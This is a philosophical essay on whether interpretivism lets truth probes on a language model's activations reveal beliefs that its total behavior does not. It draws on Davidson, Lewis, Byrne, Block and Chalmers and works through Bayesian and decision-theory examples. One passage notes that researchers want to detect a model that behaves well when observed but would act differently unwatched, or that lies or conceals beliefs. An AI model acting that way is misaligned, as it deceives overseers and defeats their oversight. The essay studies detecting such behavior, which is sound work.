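Premise 1 is close to something Davidson wrote. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote his claim that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn", and that the same goes for the speaker's beliefs.

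Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism* (1998), argues that interpretivism can't be true if the interpreter is anything like a real observer. Suppose you are walking alone through a forest and glimpse a rabbit in tall grass. You think "a rabbit", keep walking, and have forgotten it by the time you get home. You briefly believed that there was a rabbit ahead, but you did nothing that showed it. Someone who had filmed the whole walk could not distinguish you from a walker who had missed the rabbit.

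Byrne adds that looking inside your head would not necessarily help, even if a light bulb marked "rabbit" lit up there, because nothing guarantees in advance that an interpreter could work out your beliefs from such facts. The interpreter has to know what you would have done, for example that you would have mentioned the rabbit if you had met a rabbit hunter a moment later. Neither an ordinary observer nor an anthropologist among strangers knows facts of this kind, so Byrne concludes that even an ideal version of either would miss some beliefs.

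This objection counts against a certain picture of the interpreter. It does not undermine premise 1, because total behavior includes everything the system would do, and Byrne says that none of his objections assumes that behavioral dispositions fail to determine mental states. With a language model, researchers can also ask a saved state the rabbit hunter's question as often as they like, which nobody could do with the walker.

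Byrne's objection to the reasons for premise 1 is more damaging. He can find no clear argument for interpretivism in Dennett or Davidson, and the one he reconstructs from Davidson's remarks on public language fails. According to that argument, we learn a language by observing how speakers behave, and could not do so unless behavior determined what their words mean. Byrne replies that we learn a great deal about the world from things that don't determine it. A geologist learns about dinosaurs from fossils, but the fossils don't make it true that there were dinosaurs. So finding out what people believe by watching them doesn't show that their behavior determines what they believe.

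Success at predicting behavior does not settle the matter either. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that ascribing beliefs to language models can help us understand and predict what they do. But it leaves open whether belief also requires a particular kind of internal state, and acknowledges that a skeptic could accept all its results and still deny that the models believe anything. The best support for premise 1 is still the judgment about cases like Rudolfo, the tax lawyer from the spacecraft, who seems to have beliefs whatever is inside him.

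Byrne's work has also led interpretivists to specify what belief depends on. Critics have argued from it that if beliefs depend on the judgments of an ideal interpreter, they have little to do with how real people ascribe them, but if they depend on the judgments of real people, nobody can be wrong about what someone else believes. Devin Curry, in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, answers with the case of George, who poses as an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia. She hears him condemn factory farming, sees him refuse meat, and concludes that he thinks eating meat is wrong.

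Nadia has a good idea of what someone with that belief is like. Such a person avoids burgers when alone and means what they say about farming. George doesn't fit that idea, so he lacks the belief, even though Nadia judges that he has it. Curry concludes that belief depends on fitting an interpreter's model of a believer, whether or not anyone judges the fit correctly. This keeps premise 1 and explains how observed behavior can mislead. But it makes "the best interpretation" harder to pin down, since Curry (2020) reports in *Interpretivism and norms* that people ascribe beliefs by many different standards.

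Some interpretivists also take inner facts into account. Byrne discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of a computer on Mars that controls a human body with no brain. The computer stores a vast list of what a typical human would do in each situation, so the body behaves normally. Peacocke denies that the body has beliefs. Byrne is not sure, but he points out that an interpretivist who agrees with Peacocke can tell the interpreter about inner facts that would disqualify a system. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Child calls views of this kind "supplemented" because they treat interpretability as enough for belief only when certain background conditions also hold.

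On a supplemented view, a language model's internals could show that it has no beliefs at all, perhaps because it turned out to be an enormous table of stored replies. That would not help a truth probe, because once a system qualifies as a believer, its behavior still determines whether it believes that Paris is the capital of France. Robert Williams gives inner states a larger role. According to Chalmers's brief description, Williams explains the content of perception by its biological function and applies interpretivism only to thought, so what a person sees is part of the interpreter's evidence.

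Lewis's later view departs further from premise 1, since it identifies belief with an inner state that typically has the right effects in things of a given kind, and a defective member of the kind, like the calculator, can be in that state too. Byrne does not count Lewis as an interpretivist, because Lewis asked which facts settle what Karl believes, not what anyone could find out about him.

Byrne also thinks interpretivism is better put as the weaker of the two claims Child distinguished. On that claim, a probe might read a belief directly and so be evidence in its own right. But the probe still couldn't overrule the best interpretation of total behavior, because even the weaker claim implies that the belief always matches that interpretation.

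### Is a readout only about an inner state?

Interpretivists can defend premise 2 by showing how loosely beliefs match inner states. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, describes three people in a café. Mo, the barista, knows he has poured a French roast at 196°F into a stoneware mug. Delia registers only that it is a dark roast she likes and that it is very hot. She warns her three-year-old son, Roger, that the coffee is hot. Roger thinks any drinking vessel is a mug and doesn't know there are different kinds of coffee. In everyday psychology, all three count as believing that there is hot coffee in the mug, yet each represents the coffee differently and draws different conclusions. Only Roger, for example, might infer that every cup in the café holds something scary. Curry therefore separates "attitudes of belief", which people ascribe to one another, from "cognitive states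 of belief", which scientists posit as working parts of a mind.

If he is right, a probe that finds a cognitive state has not found an attitude. But a single answer from the model is not an attitude either. It is a small part of the pattern of the model's behavior, and we use it to guess at the rest. Premise 2 matters less because facts about a system's insides can also tell us about the pattern, as when the engineer predicts from a chess program's scoring rules that it will bring its queen out early.

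Premise 2 also assumes that the pattern lies wholly in outward behavior. But on Curry's account, a believer is disposed "to act, react, think, and feel" in certain ways, so a person's silent thoughts belong to the pattern as much as their remarks do. If language models have anything like silent thoughts, a readout could report one, and the readout would then be a sample of the pattern just as an answer is.

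Curry makes belief depend on ordinary people's idea of a believer, so it matters whether people think of beliefs as inner causes of behavior. If they did, having the right inner cause would be one of the conditions for fitting the idea, and probes would test that condition directly. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, argues that there are no objective grounds for thinking that people see beliefs this way. That is a claim about human psychology, so experiments could count against it.

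*Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a different reason to doubt that probes read beliefs. A belief is faulty if it is false. But a language model learns by predicting text, so its internal states are faulty only if they contribute to bad predictions. A state that misrepresented the world would not be faulty if it improved the predictions. On this argument, none of the model's internal states is a belief, even if it represents something.

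The argument seems to prove too much. Natural selection favored brain states that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and we still call some of those states false beliefs. The argument also applies better to a model trained only on prediction than to one that developers then trained to give correct answers. Interpretivists can reply further that they ascribe beliefs to the whole system, so what its parts are for doesn't settle what it believes.

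### Where a readout gets its credentials

Taken literally, premise 3 is false of truth probes, since researchers label the training sentences from general knowledge, not by interpreting the model. Chalmers treats this as a limit on the method, because someone has to know the facts to train the probe, and that is easier in a board game than in ordinary life. But to infer that a probe that detects truth also detects belief, researchers have to assume that the model is mostly right about plain matters, which applies the principle of charity. The case for thinking that the probe detects belief therefore does depend on interpretation, though less directly than premise 3 suggests.

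Interventions seem to provide better independent evidence, but describing their results still involves interpretation. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and then trained probes to read the state of the board from its activations. A probe might report a black tile on square e4, for example. When researchers altered the activations to match a white tile there, the network chose moves more suited to a white tile. This establishes, without any interpretation, that the inner state affects the moves. But calling the moves suited to a white tile applies the interpreter's reasoning to that square, because it treats them as what a player would do who took the tile to be white.

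Someone also has to choose what to call the state. Friedman and Duede point out that probes on Othello networks gave very different results depending on whether researchers sorted the squares by color or by whose turn it was. They worry that there are similar alternatives to "true". Labeling a training set by "widely believed by experts" would give nearly the same labels, so a probe trained on either would look much the same.

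Even if the state tracks what the model takes to be true, it may not be belief. Friedman and Duede compare belief with what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which is treating a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. A defense lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent. What she accepts depends on the setting and the stakes, while what she believes changes with new evidence but stays the same when she goes home. A probe trained only on true and false sentences cannot tell the two apart in a language model, because doing so requires changing the stakes and the evidence and seeing what the model does.

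A theory of representation does not by itself avoid this argument, because a model could represent a proposition without believing it, for example when it is writing what a character in a story thinks. On what Chalmers calls information principles, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of training. A researcher could measure that correlation without interpreting anyone, but anyone who says it is enough for belief has given up premise 1.

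So premise 3 is nearly right. At some point, our reasons for trusting a probe for belief have to rest on assumptions about what a sensible system in the model's position would believe, or on what the model does. But this leaves open how much we can learn from the probe.

### How much a reading can add

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher has watched a model's behavior and thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the model believes some sentence. Her probe returns "true" with probability 0.9 if the model believes the sentence and 0.2 if it doesn't. She runs it, and it returns "true".

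If the model believes 500 of 1,000 sentences in the same position, and the probe returns "true" for 450 of those 500 and for 100 of the others, then the model believes 450 of the 550 sentences with a "true" reading. That reading therefore raises the probability of belief from 0.5 to 450/550, or about 0.82. Bayes' theorem gives the same result: (0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82. A "false" reading would have lowered the probability to 50/450, or about 0.11.

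She has therefore learned a good deal from the reading that she had not learned from the observed behavior. Similarly, if a brain scan had proved reliable on George's other opinions, a "false" reading on vegetarianism would have given Nadia good reason to wonder what he ate at home. This is compatible with interpretivism, because George's behavior when Nadia isn't there is what makes the reading correct.

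Now suppose that the researcher knows the model's total behavior, and that this behavior settles that the model believes all 1,000 sentences. The probe still returns "false" for about 100 of them, but the probability of belief was 1 before the reading and is 1 after it, so the probe adds no evidence. In practice, no one can run a model on every possible input, so there is always some behavior that nobody has seen, and a probe can be evidence about it.

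The calculation also assumes that the reading doesn't just repeat evidence the researcher already has. If the probe only detects that the model is about to answer "yes", and she has already seen it answer "yes", she should expect a "true" reading whether or not the model believes the sentence. The reading then leaves the probability at 0.5 and can't help her catch the model lying.

The figures 0.9 and 0.2 also may not hold for cases unlike those from which she estimated them. Friedman and Duede report that Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on affirmative statements, and that Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that it failed to generalize to negated ones. Suppose the researcher's probe similarly fails on unfamiliar sentences, returning "true" about half the time whatever the model believes. The table compares this with three other possibilities, all starting from 0.5.

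| Condition of the probe | Chance of "true" if the model believes the sentence | Chance of "true" if it doesn't | Probability of belief after a "true" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as tested | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Degraded | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 30 percent chance that it has degraded | 0.795 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Reversed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The values in the third row are weighted averages. For a sentence that the model believes, the chance of a "true" reading is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.795. A probe could end up reversed if it responded to familiar pairings of words, returning "true" for "Paris is not the capital of France" because "Paris" and "France" often appear together. The researcher could correct for this if she knew about it. Otherwise she would arrive at 0.82 when the right figure was 0.18, and she couldn't tell from the reading that it was wrong.

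To find out which row applies, the researcher has to run the probe on unfamiliar sentences for which she already knows what the model believes, and she can know that only by charity or from the model's behavior. A probe can thus give new information even though its reliability can be established only through interpretation, but how much it gives depends on how well interpretation has established that reliability. This is easy enough to check for negated sentences about capitals. It is much harder for a belief that the model conceals, because the researcher must extrapolate from beliefs that it does not conceal, like the scientist who hoped to read Sam's real opinion of his son's paintings.

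### The thermometer

The step from premise 3 to the conclusion seems to assume that an instrument can never be used to correct the standard it was calibrated against. Thermometers are a counterexample. As Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), people first judged hot and cold by touch, and they trusted early thermoscopes, devices that respond to heat but have no numerical scale, because these mostly agreed with touch. Later they used the instruments to correct judgments made by touch.

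A simple experiment shows why that was reasonable. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into the same lukewarm water, it feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. The water can't be both, so at least one hand is misleading, and a thermoscope that gives a single reading is a better guide than either. People first trusted the thermoscope because it generally agreed with touch, but that was no reason to side with touch every time the two disagreed.

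Chang calls the process "epistemic iteration". The HPS Podcast explains that an inquiry starts from an imperfect position and then uses its own results to correct that position. This conflicts with foundationalism, which *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* describes as the theory that certain beliefs are justified without support from others. Its rival, coherentism, holds that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Premise 3 supports the conclusion only if justification runs in one direction, from interpretation to the probe. If it can also run from the probe to interpretation, we may come to trust the probe enough to correct some of the interpretations we first used to validate it.

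The case of the two hands has a close parallel. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question in one wording and "no" in another, while a well-tested probe gives the same reading both times. The researcher then has some reason to think that the model holds one view and that an awkward wording produced the odd answer. She can't be as sure of this as we are that the water has one temperature, because a believer may hold conflicting views. Friedman and Duede mention theories on which a person's beliefs are fragmented, with different settings bringing out different ones. She would need to try more wordings to find out whether the model is like this.

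The correction here is to observed behavior, which the argument permits. The analogy would have to go further to show that a probe can overrule total behavior, and the interpretivist replies that it fails there. Thermometers could correct touch because there was a physical quantity that both could measure correctly or incorrectly.

Even so, it took a long time to find out what thermometers were measuring. NYU's course notes on *Inventing Temperature* reproduce Chang's comparison of three liquids. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all read 0 and 100 at the two fixed points, but when mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water 26. Finding out which liquid expands evenly with temperature would require a thermometer already known to be right. Some people held that each liquid defined its own standard, while others held that any liquid would do as long as everyone agreed on it. A realist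 had to say that at most one was right.

Two probes trained on the same sentences could agree about capital cities and differ over sentences unlike those in their training. Repeated correction of temperature measurements eventually led to a theory of heat and to definite values. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* denies that the same happens when researchers try to measure quality of life, because what "quality of life" means can't be standardized in that way. An interpretivist will say that belief is like quality of life, and that there is no further quantity beyond the pattern for instruments to measure more accurately.

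Curry develops this answer by comparing belief with color. A surface reflects a certain percentage of light at each wavelength, and an instrument can measure this profile exactly. But surfaces with different profiles can look the same color, and one surface can look different to different people. In the 2010s, a widely shared photograph of a striped dress looked white and gold to about 60 percent of viewers and blue and black to about 30 percent. Curry concludes that an object's color depends on how it looks to perceivers as well as on its surface, much as wood is nutritious for termites but not for us. A reflectance reading is excellent evidence of how something will look, but it couldn't show that ripe tomatoes have never been red. Likewise, on Curry's view, an inner state couldn't show that a person lacks a belief when all their dispositions fit that belief.

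One could reply that nobody could have known beforehand that temperature was a quantity. The people who first compared thermoscopes with their own hands had no theory of heat, and they might have found only a loose family of sensations. Whether something more uniform lies behind belief is also a question for research, and an interpretivist can't rule it out in advance. If one kind of inner state turned out to explain nearly everything a model does with a proposition, including when its behavior goes wrong, the comparison with temperature would look better than the comparison with color. The evidence about people doesn't yet favor this. Curry quotes the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko, who is not an orthodox interpretivist, as saying that realism about belief lacks "adequate empirical support".

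An instrument may be useful even if it doesn't measure a deeper quantity. Barwich and Chang argue in *Sensory Measurements* that measurements of sensation are real measurements, and that researchers improve them by epistemic iteration. Similarly, probes could make people better at ascribing beliefs even if belief is nothing more than the pattern. For instance, they might reveal that interpreters put too much weight on how confidently a model phrases its answers, and further observation of the model could confirm this.

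Even if researchers found a uniform inner state, interpretivists would not have to agree that it was the belief. Curry thinks that physicists may call the reflectance of a surface its color, as long as nobody confuses that with the color people see. Similarly, he thinks that researchers may call a cognitive state a belief, as long as nobody confuses it with the attitude. A probe would then settle which cognitive state a system is in, but its total behavior would settle which attitude it has.

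Researchers who are worried about deception have a reason to care about the attitude, so this is more than a quarrel over a word. They want to know whether a model that behaves well under observation would act differently if it thought nobody was watching, and what it would do then is part of its total behavior. They would have no reason to fear an inner state that would not affect what the model did in any circumstances.

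## When behavior leaves the question of belief open

Philosophers have argued that two systems could behave alike in all possible circumstances and still differ in what they believe, in which case behavior doesn't determine belief. One system might work so differently inside from the other that it seems to have no beliefs at all. Or a single pattern of behavior might fit two incompatible accounts of what a system believes and wants. If inner facts settled such cases, a readout of an AI's internal states could do more than help researchers predict behavior they haven't yet seen.

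### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a computer taking an hour-long Turing test in which a judge types to it. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which the machine's part is sensible. When the judge types a line, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with that line, picks one and types its second line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, picks one and types the fourth. It never gives a foolish answer, but it only searches a list. Block thought any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

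Ned Block defended psychologism, the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, even though only one is intelligent.

Block was writing about intelligence, but a similar argument applies to belief. The machine says that Paris is the capital of France and gives sensible advice about a state visit, so the best interpretation of its behavior is that it believes Paris is the capital. But if a machine that only searches a list believes nothing, being interpretable in this way isn't enough for belief.

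Davidson could answer that a typed conversation hides too much, since he wanted to see how a system deals with the world. That answer doesn't work against Peacocke's brainless body, which is controlled by a computer on Mars. It walks around in the rain, opens umbrellas and talks to its neighbors, and an interpreter who followed it for a lifetime would find nothing wrong. Davidson could still deny that it has beliefs because it never learned anything from rain or umbrellas, but that objection rests on the body's history and doesn't require him to look inside.

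### Is the machine possible?

The usual reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose the judge types only 100 words in the hour, and that at each point about ten words would make sense. The judge could type 10^100 different things, and the machine needs replies to all of them. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so even with one conversation stored on each atom, the list would need 10^20 universes.

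The reply matters in practice because anything that physically exists and can talk sensibly about almost any topic must use the same stored information in many different conversations. Sensible conversation on a wide range of topics is therefore strong evidence about how a system is organized inside. A language model with a trillion weights can't be a list of this kind, though it may have memorized many passages.

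The reply doesn't rescue the claim that total behavior determines belief. That claim is about what belief is, so even a merely possible machine counts against it. An interpretivist does better to question the intuition that the machine has no beliefs. People who picture the machine probably think of a filing cabinet, and nobody has any experience of a list with 10^100 entries. Someone who accepts that the balsa-wood entity described earlier has beliefs can consistently accept that the list machine has them too, but this will persuade few people who didn't already hold the view.

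### What an inner requirement concedes

An interpretivist who finds Block's case convincing can supplement the view with the condition that a believer's behavior must not come from a stored list of replies. How much weight this gives to readouts depends on whether the condition applies to a system as a whole or to each belief separately. Suppose a model answers nearly all geography questions by combining information flexibly, but has a separate memorized reply for every question anyone could ask about Burkina Faso. If the condition applies to the whole system, the model passes, and its behavior shows that it believes Ouagadougou is the capital. If the condition applies to each belief, the model lacks this one, and researchers could use internal evidence to deny it the belief even though its behavior fits perfectly.

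Block's example supports only the condition on whole systems. His machine seems mindless because nothing in it does any thinking on any subject. The model does plenty of thinking, and people also know some things by rote. When rote knowledge falls short of belief, behavior usually shows it, as when a child can recite that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso but can't say which country's president lives there. An interpretivist can therefore accept the condition on whole systems without treating truth probes as decisive about single beliefs.

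Requiring beliefs to be inner causes, as Lewis did, doesn't clearly exclude Block's machine either. For Lewis, a believer's total state has the causal role, and the total state of Block's machine is its current place in the list. From each place, any input leads to a sensible reply and a new place, so each place has the effects a system of beliefs and desires should have. To exclude the machine, one has to say something about how the state must be organized, which Lewis left open.

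### One umbrella, two explanations

Kurt looks out of the window and takes an umbrella. One interpreter thinks that his credence in rain is 0.8. Another thinks it is 0.4 and ascribes different desires to him. With invented utilities, the two interpretations look like this:

| Act | First: if it rains (0.8) | First: if it stays dry (0.2) | Second: if it rains (0.4) | Second: if it stays dry (0.6) | Expected utility on both |
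|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Go out without it | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Stay at home | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3.0 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6 on the first interpretation and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 on the second. The second interpreter calculated her utilities with the rule u′(a,s) = u(a,s) × p(s)/p′(s), where u(a,s) is the first interpreter's utility for act a in state s, and p and p′ are the first and second interpreters' credences. She doubled every utility in the rain column, because 0.8/0.4 = 2, and divided every utility in the dry column by three, because 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. These changes cancel the change in credence, so every act keeps its expected utility, including acts that Kurt has never considered.

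Watching how Kurt responds to new evidence won't distinguish between the interpretations. Suppose he sees a clear sky, which he thinks is eight times as likely on a dry day as on a rainy one. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in rain falls from 0.8 to 1/3 on the first interpretation and from 0.4 to 1/13 on the second. On the first, going out without the umbrella is now worth 6 and taking it is worth 3.67. On the second, the values are 2.77 and 1.69. Both interpretations predict that he will leave the umbrella behind. Each value on the first is about 2.17 times the corresponding value on the second, so the two always rank the acts in the same order.

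Betting doesn't settle the question either. Kurt can have a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it stays dry, and he chooses the bet on rain. The first interpreter concludes that he thinks rain is more likely. The second says he thinks dry weather is more likely but values a dollar six times as much if it rains. Herrmann and Levinstein's method of finding out what a person believes by offering dollar bets depends on assuming that a dollar is worth the same to the person either way.

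Kurt may also say that it will probably rain. The second interpreter then has to suppose that Kurt is lying or that he means something else by "probably". Lewis's principles count against the first supposition, because they require an interpretation on which speakers are normally truthful. Davidson's interpreter has to work out meanings along with beliefs, and so can't rule out the second so quickly.

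### Can a theorem separate belief from desire?

Davidson and Lewis both admired a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved and Richard Jeffrey used in his decision theory. If a person's preferences meet certain conditions, the theorem gives credences and utilities that represent those preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, argue that no existing theorem of this kind lets an interpreter work out a person's beliefs from their choices. Some allow several incompatible sets of credences, some impose conditions that no real person meets, and some require information that a radical interpreter couldn't have.

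In Jeffrey's own theory, a person's preferences don't settle her credences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine Karla, who considers two propositions. One is that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and the other is the same except that the snow is in Copenhagen. She would like both to be true, and it seems she must find one likelier than the other or find them equally likely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson show that we can't tell which from her preferences.

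Suppose, using invented numbers, that Karla's credence in the London proposition is 0.10 and its utility to her is 6, while her credence in the Copenhagen proposition is 0.12 and its utility is 2. She thinks Copenhagen is more likely. Now suppose we multiply each credence by 1 + 0.1 × the proposition's utility, and divide the utility by the same number. For London, the credence becomes 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.16 and the utility 6/1.6 = 3.75. For Copenhagen, they become 0.12 × 1.2 = 0.144 and 2/1.2 = 1.67. Applied to all her attitudes, this change preserves all her preferences, including her preference for the London proposition over the Copenhagen one, but she now thinks London is more likely.

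The change works only if all of Karla's utilities are above −10, since otherwise a credence would become zero or negative. One could block all such changes by assuming that there is no limit to how strong her preferences can be, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that this is true of people.

They also point out that the possible difference shrinks as a credence approaches 0. It also shrinks near 1, because a proposition is almost certain when its negation is almost ruled out. So unless a model's utilities are extreme, this problem has fairly little effect on its belief that Paris is the capital of France. It can have a much larger effect on beliefs about uncertain matters, such as whether it will rain tomorrow.

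For Davidson, the problem also affects meaning. His interpreter needs to know which sentences Karla holds true before applying the principle of charity to them. Suppose she holds a sentence true when her credence in it is above 0.5. If her preferences fit both credences of 0.6 in one sentence and 0.4 in another and the reverse, they don't determine which sentence she holds true. The interpreter then doesn't know which of the two to interpret as true under the principle of charity.

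### Three repairs, and what they cost

Decision theorists have ways of getting unique credences, though they didn't design them for radical interpreters. Leonard Savage assumed that for every outcome there is an act that produces it whatever happens, and that each outcome is equally good whatever happens. The second assumption would exclude the second interpretation of Kurt, on which an afternoon at home is worth 6 in rain and 1 in dry weather.

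Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the assumption requires preferences about impossible acts. If Karla thinks there is some chance that a meteorite will soon kill everyone, the assumption requires an act that has the same outcome for her whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. A later version of the theory needs only two such acts, but those would be impossible too. The objection is less damaging in the umbrella case, because many outcomes seem equally good in any weather. But an interpreter who assumes that an afternoon at home is equally good for Kurt in any weather has assumed something about his desires, which she was supposed to discover.

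Richard Bradley showed that preferences among conditional statements would also give unique credences. For example, someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if it is beef. An interpreter can offer Karla chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but no choice of dinners would show which conditional she would rather have true. Davidson proposed having her choose between sentences instead, but the interpreter would first have to know which of her words means "if". In Davidson's method, the interpreter starts by finding her word for "not both". From that, the interpreter can work out the other words whose effect depends only on whether the sentences they join are true, but Bradley's "if" isn't one of them.

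James Joyce instead added a basic fact about which of two propositions a person is more confident in. This fixes the person's credences, but it doesn't follow from their preferences, so Hattiangadi and Stefánsson conclude that it doesn't help someone who starts from behavior. A researcher might, however, hope to read this kind of fact from a model's activations.

### Lewis without the theorem

Elliott replies that Lewis never expected preferences alone to settle beliefs. Lewis wrote that the fit between attitudes and causal roles would underdetermine their contents "very badly", and he added a second group of constraints that rule out unintelligible beliefs and desires. A basic craving for a saucer of mud is unintelligible. So is a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. It would also be unintelligible for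 Kurt to value everything six times as much on a rainy day, so an interpreter has a reason to reject that reading of him.

Elliott also rejects the step from choices to preferences. Karl is cycling when he sees another cyclist coming toward him in the same lane. He would most like to change lanes, then to continue and let the other rider go around him, and least of all to stop. To check that he prefers continuing to stopping, one might ask what he would do if he couldn't change lanes. But if he learned that he couldn't, he might suppose that the other rider couldn't either, and stop. Taking away an option changes what Karl believes, so his choice wouldn't reveal what he prefers now. Elliott recommends looking instead at how people would respond to evidence. That is better psychology, but as the clear-sky example showed, responses to evidence can leave the two interpretations of Kurt tied,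 and then we have to choose between them by judging which desires are reasonable.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate an appeal to charity. They object that to say what Karla ought to believe, the interpreter has to know how she understands her evidence and what she expected before she had it, and these are facts about her mind. Elliott answers that Lewis didn't need to settle those facts first, because his account defines experiences, beliefs and desires together, in terms of what reaches the senses and what the body does. This seems to answer the charge of circularity, since one can solve several equations at once without knowing any of the unknowns beforehand. But it doesn't show that only one set of experiences, beliefs and desires fits what reaches Karla's senses and what her body does.

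Karla's case is harder for Lewis than Kurt's, because her desires are intelligible on both interpretations. If she has read that Copenhagen gets more snow, charity favors the interpretation on which she expects more snow there. She might also say "Copenhagen, of course" when asked which city will get more. If neither her evidence nor anything she would say favors one city, it is no longer obvious that she thinks either is likelier to get more snow. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about what she believes and conclude that radical interpretation fails to find it. Lewis could reply that in such a case Karla's attitudes are indeterminate.

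### Natural properties and temperature scales

Lewis's best-known defense against indeterminacy concerns what thoughts and words are about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to green things up to a certain time and to blue things afterward. Until that time, everything a speaker says about green emeralds fits the hypothesis that "green" means grue. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them really resemble one another. Green is more natural than grue, so it is the better candidate for what the speaker means.

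Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that appealing to naturalness doesn't help with credences, because one set of credences needn't be any more natural than another. On both interpretations, Kurt's attitudes are about the same rain, and 0.4 is as natural a number as 0.8. Elliott gives naturalness little importance, saying it was only one of several constraints in Lewis's theory.

A constraint on content may matter more in what Robert Williams calls the bubble puzzle. A "bubble" interpretation attributes to a person very low credence in anything outside their immediate surroundings and no concern for it, yet still fits what they do. The counterpart for a language model would attribute to it attitudes only about strings of text and none about things in the world, such as France. Chalmers says it is "tricky" to determine whether such models' attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world.

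Davidson was more relaxed, and thought equally good interpretations are like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. One of his examples is a theory on which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is then true exactly when it is true on the ordinary theory. An interpreter can use either theory, as long as she doesn't mix them.

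Davidson's comparison with temperature scales fits the Rome example better than the umbrella example. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and the warmer of two rooms has the higher temperature on both scales. But Kurt's two interpreters disagree about whether he thinks rain is more likely than not. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson cite William Child and Ian Hacking among those who doubt that the indeterminacy in Davidson's theory is as superficial as he suggested.

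A defender of Davidson could reply that the umbrella interpretations also have a conversion rule, the one that produced the second set of utilities. The real facts about Kurt would then be the ones that both interpretations share, such as the order in which he ranks his options. The 0.8 would be as much an artifact of the interpreter's scheme as 20 is of the Celsius scale. This reply is consistent, but it means there is no fact about whether Kurt thinks it will probably rain.

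Lewis also compared the contents of attitudes to temperature readings, and Elliott develops the comparison differently. We use numbers to keep track of how temperatures are related, and we need a zero point and a unit to settle which number goes with which temperature. Similarly, judgments about which beliefs and desires are reasonable settle which content goes with which attitude. These judgments are less arbitrary than the choice of a zero, since on Lewis's view they are part of what everybody means by "belief".

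### A log of a machine's thoughts

Chalmers thinks AI allows a new version of Lewis's project, and he calls this version computational interpretation. It starts from the algorithm a system runs, the states it is in, and relevant facts about its surroundings, rather than from all the physical facts. Chalmers points out that researchers can know nearly all of this about an AI system, but nobody could know as much about Karl.

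Chalmers proposes trying to build a "thought logging" system that would take these facts as input and list the AI system's attitudes over time. His small chess example has four entries: the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for any q. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments, or only the most significant attitudes. He would also like the log to show the reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it. He expects the work to take decades.

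*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, raises indeterminacy as an objection to this plan. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, there may be no unique sequence of beliefs, desires and intentions to log. The log would then reflect the choices of whoever built the logging system. The abstract concludes that one must either give up interpretivism or find constraints of ideal rationality or behavior strict enough to single out one set of attitudes.

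Kurt's case shows that constraints of either sort can fail to settle what someone believes. Both interpretations have him maximizing expected utility perfectly and agree about everything he would do, so neither ideal rationality nor behavior can decide between them. Lewis's constraints on reasonable desires do better. In the chess example, a rival log might list a credence of 0.4 and a much stronger desire to win in the positions where the queen move works. That log would be implausible if programmers had fixed the value of a win in advance. Researchers have less evidence about what a language model wants, because it acquires any goals it has in training.

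A log can still be useful when some of its entries are indeterminate. A cautious logging system could record only what all the surviving interpretations share, much as Lewis suggested crediting Karl only with the attitudes on which rival schemes agree. It would record that Kurt ranks taking the umbrella first and leave his credence in rain blank. Chalmers accepts that theories that derive content from how a system uses its states, including interpretivism, often leave much indeterminate. He favors combining them with facts about what information the states carry.

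### Does a reading of 0.8 break the tie?

Suppose an AI agent decides whether to pack an umbrella for its owner, and all its behavior fits both sets of numbers in Kurt's table. A researcher gives it the sentence "It will rain today", runs a truth probe on its activations and gets 0.8.

The researcher can't assume that the probe's output is the agent's credence. The output is the classifier's estimate of how likely the sentence is to be true, given the activations. The agent might be certain of rain while the classifier's output is close to 0.5. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend probing from belief-like states to probabilities. But suppose the researcher has solved this problem, and the reading tracks a quantity the agent uses in its decisions.

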